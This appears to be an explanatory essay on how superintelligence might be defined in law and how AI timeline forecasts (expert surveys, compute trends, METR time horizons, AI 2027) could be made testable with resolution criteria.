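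Standards don't always become clearer, though. In the late 1990s Montana had no numerical speed limit for cars in daytime and required drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent". A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague, and the legislature then set a limit of 75. The US Supreme Court tried in four cases from 2007 onwards to interpret a clause in a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury", then gave up and declared it void for vagueness in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Criminal laws, including the Sanders–Casar ban, have to give people fair notice of what they forbid.

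Courts also need a supply of cases. Car accidents happen every day, and most are small enough for society to learn from. There may be very few superintelligence cases, and if the sponsors are right about the danger, society can't safely wait to learn from the first one. A precedent about a 2026 model might also be little help with a 2028 model that works differently.

Nuclear power shows how a vague statute can still lead to rules that engineers can apply. American law requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a phrase too general to design a reactor from. The regulator has turned it into detailed technical rules, and a company needs permission before it builds a reactor and again before it operates one. Engineers work to the rules and the licence, and the statutory phrase mostly guides the regulators who write them.

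The Sanders–Casar bill would create part of such a system. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before development and get final approval before public release. A developer of advanced AI below the banned level could therefore ask the department before building, so a loose definition in the statute would do little harm. But nobody could get a licence for superintelligence, because the ban would be permanent. A developer near that boundary would have to rely on the statute's wording unless the department's rules defined the boundary more exactly.

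Engineers usually deal with an uncertain boundary by staying well away from it. A manufacturer that wants its truck to stay under a weight limit of 4,536 kilograms can aim for 4,300. A compute limit allows the same margin because the developer chooses the number of operations. It is harder to leave a margin below a capability threshold, because developers choose the data and computing power and find out afterwards what the model can do. Under a ban on *developing* a superintelligence, a developer could commit the offence before anyone had tested the model. An engineer who estimated a 10% chance that the next training run would cross the threshold would have to ask whether a jury would consider it reckless to proceed, and whether anyone can forecast this well enough for the estimate to be useful.

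## Are forecasts of superintelligence testable predictions?

An engineer who gives the next training run a 10% chance of crossing a legal threshold is making a forecast. People learn how far to trust forecasts by comparing many of them with what happened. If a weather forecaster gives each of 100 days a 10% chance of rain, and a rain gauge records rain on about ten of them, the forecaster's numbers deserve some trust. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for superintelligence, although company plans, contracts, safeguards and laws all depend on how soon people expect it.

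### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. For a forecast of rain, they might require at least 0.2 millimetres in the gauge at Heathrow from one midnight to the next, as reported by Britain's Met Office. This specifies the event, the deadline, the evidence and the judge. Resolution criteria are much like an acceptance test, but they apply to a claim about the world instead of a product.

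The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report*, and the last of its nine predictions for the year from October 2026 is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, calls Benaich one of the few forecasters who grade themselves every year. He counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But the AGI prediction is the only one of the nine without a definition, so he has nothing to grade it against.

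Suppose a forecaster gave "AGI in 2027" an 80% chance. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that developers use to train language models, the forecaster loses 0.32 bits if AGI arrives and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% loses 1 bit either way. If two graders disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the same systems are AGI, one will score the forecaster as much better than a coin toss and the other as much worse.

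### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A group of 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

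The forecasts put full automation of labor 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, but full automation, as Grace and colleagues defined it, can't become possible later than high-level machine intelligence. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The instructions don't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told participants to consider feasibility rather than adoption and to ignore jobs, such as jury service, in which being human is an advantage in itself.

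The lead-up to the question may explain some of the difference. Before giving a date for full automation, participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably name a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task".

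The gap matters because it is so large. Participants estimated that high-level machine intelligence was 24 years away, and a change of wording moved the answer by almost three times as much. In the year before the survey, which included the release of ChatGPT, the estimate for high-level machine intelligence had moved by only 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a similar gap among 352 researchers, who put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away and full automation 122 years away. Two experts' dates may therefore differ because they answered different questions, so any comparison should start with what each was asked.

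Neither question has usable resolution criteria, because nobody can check "every task". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by another group that came closer. It asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, with tasks taken from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. This definition fixes the tasks, the people and the date. Participants gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060, later than the 2047 in the 2023 survey, although the 2019 definition looks easier to meet. Four years of AI progress probably explain part of the difference.

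Newer surveys define AGI more precisely, but the forecast dates still differ. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from LEAP, its panel of experts and successful amateur forecasters. Lee reports that the panel defines AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person, and that its median date is 2050. Benaich's date is 23 years earlier. He may expect faster progress than the panel does, or he may just be using an easier definition of AGI.

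### Extrapolating from computing power

Some forecasters extrapolate measured trends instead of polling experts. Genewein and colleagues start from "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, and multiply three annual growth factors:

hardware per dollar (1.5) × investment (2.5) × efficiency of algorithms (3) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year, which would compound to 10-billion-fold growth in a decade, and warn that each factor is uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the gain from algorithms at about sixfold a year instead of threefold, and doubling that one factor multiplies the ten-year total by 1,024.

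The investment factor is the least likely to last. An industry that spent $500 billion on hardware in one year and multiplied its spending by 2.5 every year would be spending about $122 trillion six years later, roughly the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending slows, the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year.

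Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would predict only an input, and Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell how compute translates into capability. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would bring three equal improvements if each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, but it would make AI a thousand times more capable if capability rises in proportion to compute. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that such claims lack a unit, a weakness the Epoch index shares.

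### Time horizons

METR's time horizon supplies a unit that people understand, working time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length))

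An agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a person needs, and the agent may finish much sooner. If the horizon is 16 hours and the slope is 0.6, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 3.2 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports both the 50% and 80% horizons.

According to METR (2026), horizons doubled about every 196 days, or seven months, from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If horizons kept growing at that rate, about tenfold a year, they would pass 27,000 hours, or 15 working years, by November 2029. If they doubled every seven months instead, they would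 reach about 950 hours by then.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

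Equal multiples of human time also do not always represent equal steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relationship was close to linear on METR's logarithmic scale, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

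A forecaster also has to decide what horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this requires from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. By August the same three forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

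Horizons are even shorter when measured on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with records of how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics reply that some real tasks may be impossible, whereas people have completed most benchmark tasks. They also say that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's, which Naam couldn't check because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

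With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, each of these uncertainties translates into a delay:

| Source of uncertainty | Factor | Shift in the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in the human times | 2.3 | 4 months |
| Needing a three-year horizon instead of a one-year one | 3 | 6 months |
| Benchmark tasks compared with OpenAI's internal work | 33 | 18 months |

The last row assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks. Naam argues that horizons on real work grow much more slowly, in which case the delay would lengthen every year.

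All of this concerns software and AI research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found time horizons more than a hundred times longer in some than in others. Epoch AI finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that it may not extend to other work.

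The whole chain from chips to superintelligence has at least six links, and the evidence gets weaker along the way:

| Link | Main evidence | Tested or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute keeps growing | Decades of cheaper hardware; a decade of rising investment and better algorithms | Tested for the past |
| More effective compute raises benchmark scores | Scaling laws, formulas that relate compute to performance | Tested over limited ranges |
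| Higher scores mean more ability at real work | Companies' internal records | Partly tested, with large gaps |
| Ability at software carries over to other fields | Scattered measurements | Mostly assumed |
| Automated research drives progress far beyond human ability | Early estimates of acceleration | Assumed |
| The result exceeds humans at nearly everything | None until someone states how to check | Undefined |

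### Legg, Metaculus and AI 2027

Forecasters can avoid the last link by naming a nearer milestone. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has expected human-level AI around 2028 since at least 2011. In November 2026, according to Digg, he gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He has suggested checking this by giving the agent a broad set of tests and, if it passes, having a team search for ordinary tasks it still fails. This comes close to resolution criteria, but it would still need a named team, a time limit for the search and a limit on the number of failures.

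The forecasting site Metaculus goes further in its long-running question about the first general AI system. A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from its instructions, average at least 90% on a set of academic questions with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Strangers could agree on whether a system had passed. But the question could stay open for years after most people thought AGI had arrived, if no company trained its best model to assemble the Ferrari. Metaculus has also asked how much time will pass between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, which must match the best humans at any task that people could do in 2021, including professional sport. Because this definition covers any task rather than a fixed set of tests, people could again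 disagree about whether a system meets it.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They included many numbers so that they could grade the scenario later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. They had expected the best score on a programming benchmark to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion.

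Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade depended on how they averaged the predictions. Progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace on a graph they had shared that contained an error. They published all of these figures, so a reader who disagrees with their choices can recalculate the grade.

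Their forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | By the end of 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

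The last change came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose most informative evidence is largely redacted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. If the estimate is right, that forecast's log loss is more than 4.6 bits. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the historical rate, in which case the old forecast might not have been wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed.

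Their milestones are explicit, but outsiders would have trouble observing them. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. No company will face that choice, so someone has to judge what a company would choose. The next milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is close to superintelligence, and the forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They describe it both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. A cheap system as good as the average office worker might meet the first description but not the second.

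Even a forecast of a single number can be hard to score. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. The horizon might be longer on the old tasks, though by March too few of them were long enough to measure it well.

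### What people concluded when AI reached a milestone

When AI systems have met a well-defined milestone, people have usually accepted the result but disagreed about what it meant. This happened with chess and again with ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in spring 2026. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", without naming a definition or test. Others disagreed, including Gary Marcus in his reply to Huang.

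The two scores also show how much detail resolution criteria need. For a question on whether any AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, the answer would depend on whether the adapter was allowed, and a forecaster in the spring could hardly have known to ask about that.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was an even clearer milestone, because mathematicians had agreed for 167 years on what would count as a proof. A few days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that the world was not yet in a "post-human Singularity", because people still set the research agenda and interpreted the results. Sam Altman had said in July that the singularity had already arrived.

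Optimists often complain that sceptics change their criteria after an AI system reaches a milestone. Sceptics sometimes do this to avoid conceding the point, but people may also learn from a success that the milestone was a poor proxy for intelligence, as they did with chess after Deep Blue won. Observers can't easily tell afterwards which has happened. They could if the sceptics had written down beforehand what they would infer from a success.

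### The sceptics' case and the forecasters' replies

Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, who questions whether AI progress will keep accelerating. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, rather than the same time as in exponential growth. If the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months.

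Each doubling comes faster than the last if research speeds up by more than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling makes research twice as fast. If the next one needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes three-quarters as long and growth accelerates, but if it needs three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long and growth slows. Thorstad argues that bottlenecks and physical limits slow progress, that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance, and that good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

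Forecasters can reply that their predictions require much less than endless acceleration. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off eventually, but they say nobody knows where, and it could be far above human ability. In one of their simplest extrapolations, Lifland and colleagues assume no further speed-up from automation and still project a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. That answers Thorstad's objection about automated research. Getting from there to superintelligence still depends on how hard the remaining problems are, which Thorstad's evidence from other fields can't settle for AI.

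Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) allows for rapid further progress in capability, but argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than capability will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Forecasts of superintelligence in 2028 and of slow economic change could therefore both come true.

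Kapoor and colleagues disagree more directly with forecasts of self-improving AI. They say most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and they see "a growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. In their own first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. METR's November update partly supports them. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

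METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so a large gap today doesn't prove the gap is permanent. To show that it is growing, researchers would have to give successive models comparable open-ended tasks and have reviewers grade the results by the same standard. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which would test their own claim as well as the forecasters'.

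### Planning with forecasts that nobody can score

A planning assumption is a statement about the future that people act on before they know whether it is true, while a design requirement is one the builder has to make true. If a town expects floods of up to three metres and builds a four-metre wall, the flood forecast is an assumption in Zave and Jackson's relation and the wall's height belongs in the specification. Similarly, a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 can give a laboratory a reason to start work on safeguards now, but it doesn't describe what the safeguards must do.

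A rough forecast is often good enough for planning. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if superintelligence arrived within three years. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival in that time is above 1%, so a planner who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both pay. The chance of early arrival can therefore matter more than the median forecast date. Participants in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, a figure that Aguilera Briones also quotes. If the precaution is instead a pause that costs $40 billion, the break-even chance rises to 40%, and the two planners disagree and need a forecast that somebody has tested.

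A company's forecast about its own product needs extra care. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher is both a forecast and a design target, and the company can meet it by improving the system or by loosening what counts as an automated researcher.

The hypothetical specification with 500 new tasks could serve as resolution criteria for a forecast about superintelligence. If its twenty specialists each spent eight hours on every task, the test would take 80,000 hours of work and cost $8 million at $100 an hour. Someone would have to commit that money before the forecasting began, because otherwise forecasters would partly be predicting whether anyone would pay for the test.

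The criteria would also have to specify what happens if the test changes. Organisers could seal a set of tasks at the start, along with rules about adapters and other software, and use it for the final comparison even if better tasks existed by then. They would need to include many more difficult tasks than seemed necessary at first, because Cotra's example shows how quickly a set can become too easy.

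A single question about 2030 would reveal little about a forecaster's skill. It takes about 67 independent questions to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a forecaster whose 65% predictions come true 65% of the time from one whose 65% predictions come true half the time. Questions about AI are far from independent, since one breakthrough can settle several at once. Forecasters would need a steady supply of questions that resolve within months and cover many fields, including nursing and management as well as software.

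Some of those questions should test individual steps in the chain of reasoning. A panel could estimate in advance how likely a model with a 1,000-hour software horizon is to run a clinical trial competently, or how much faster a laboratory will improve its models after it automates coding. Accurate estimates would give the assumption that software ability carries over to other work a track record, while inaccurate ones would show forecasters which step to doubt years before anyone had to decide whether a superintelligence had arrived.
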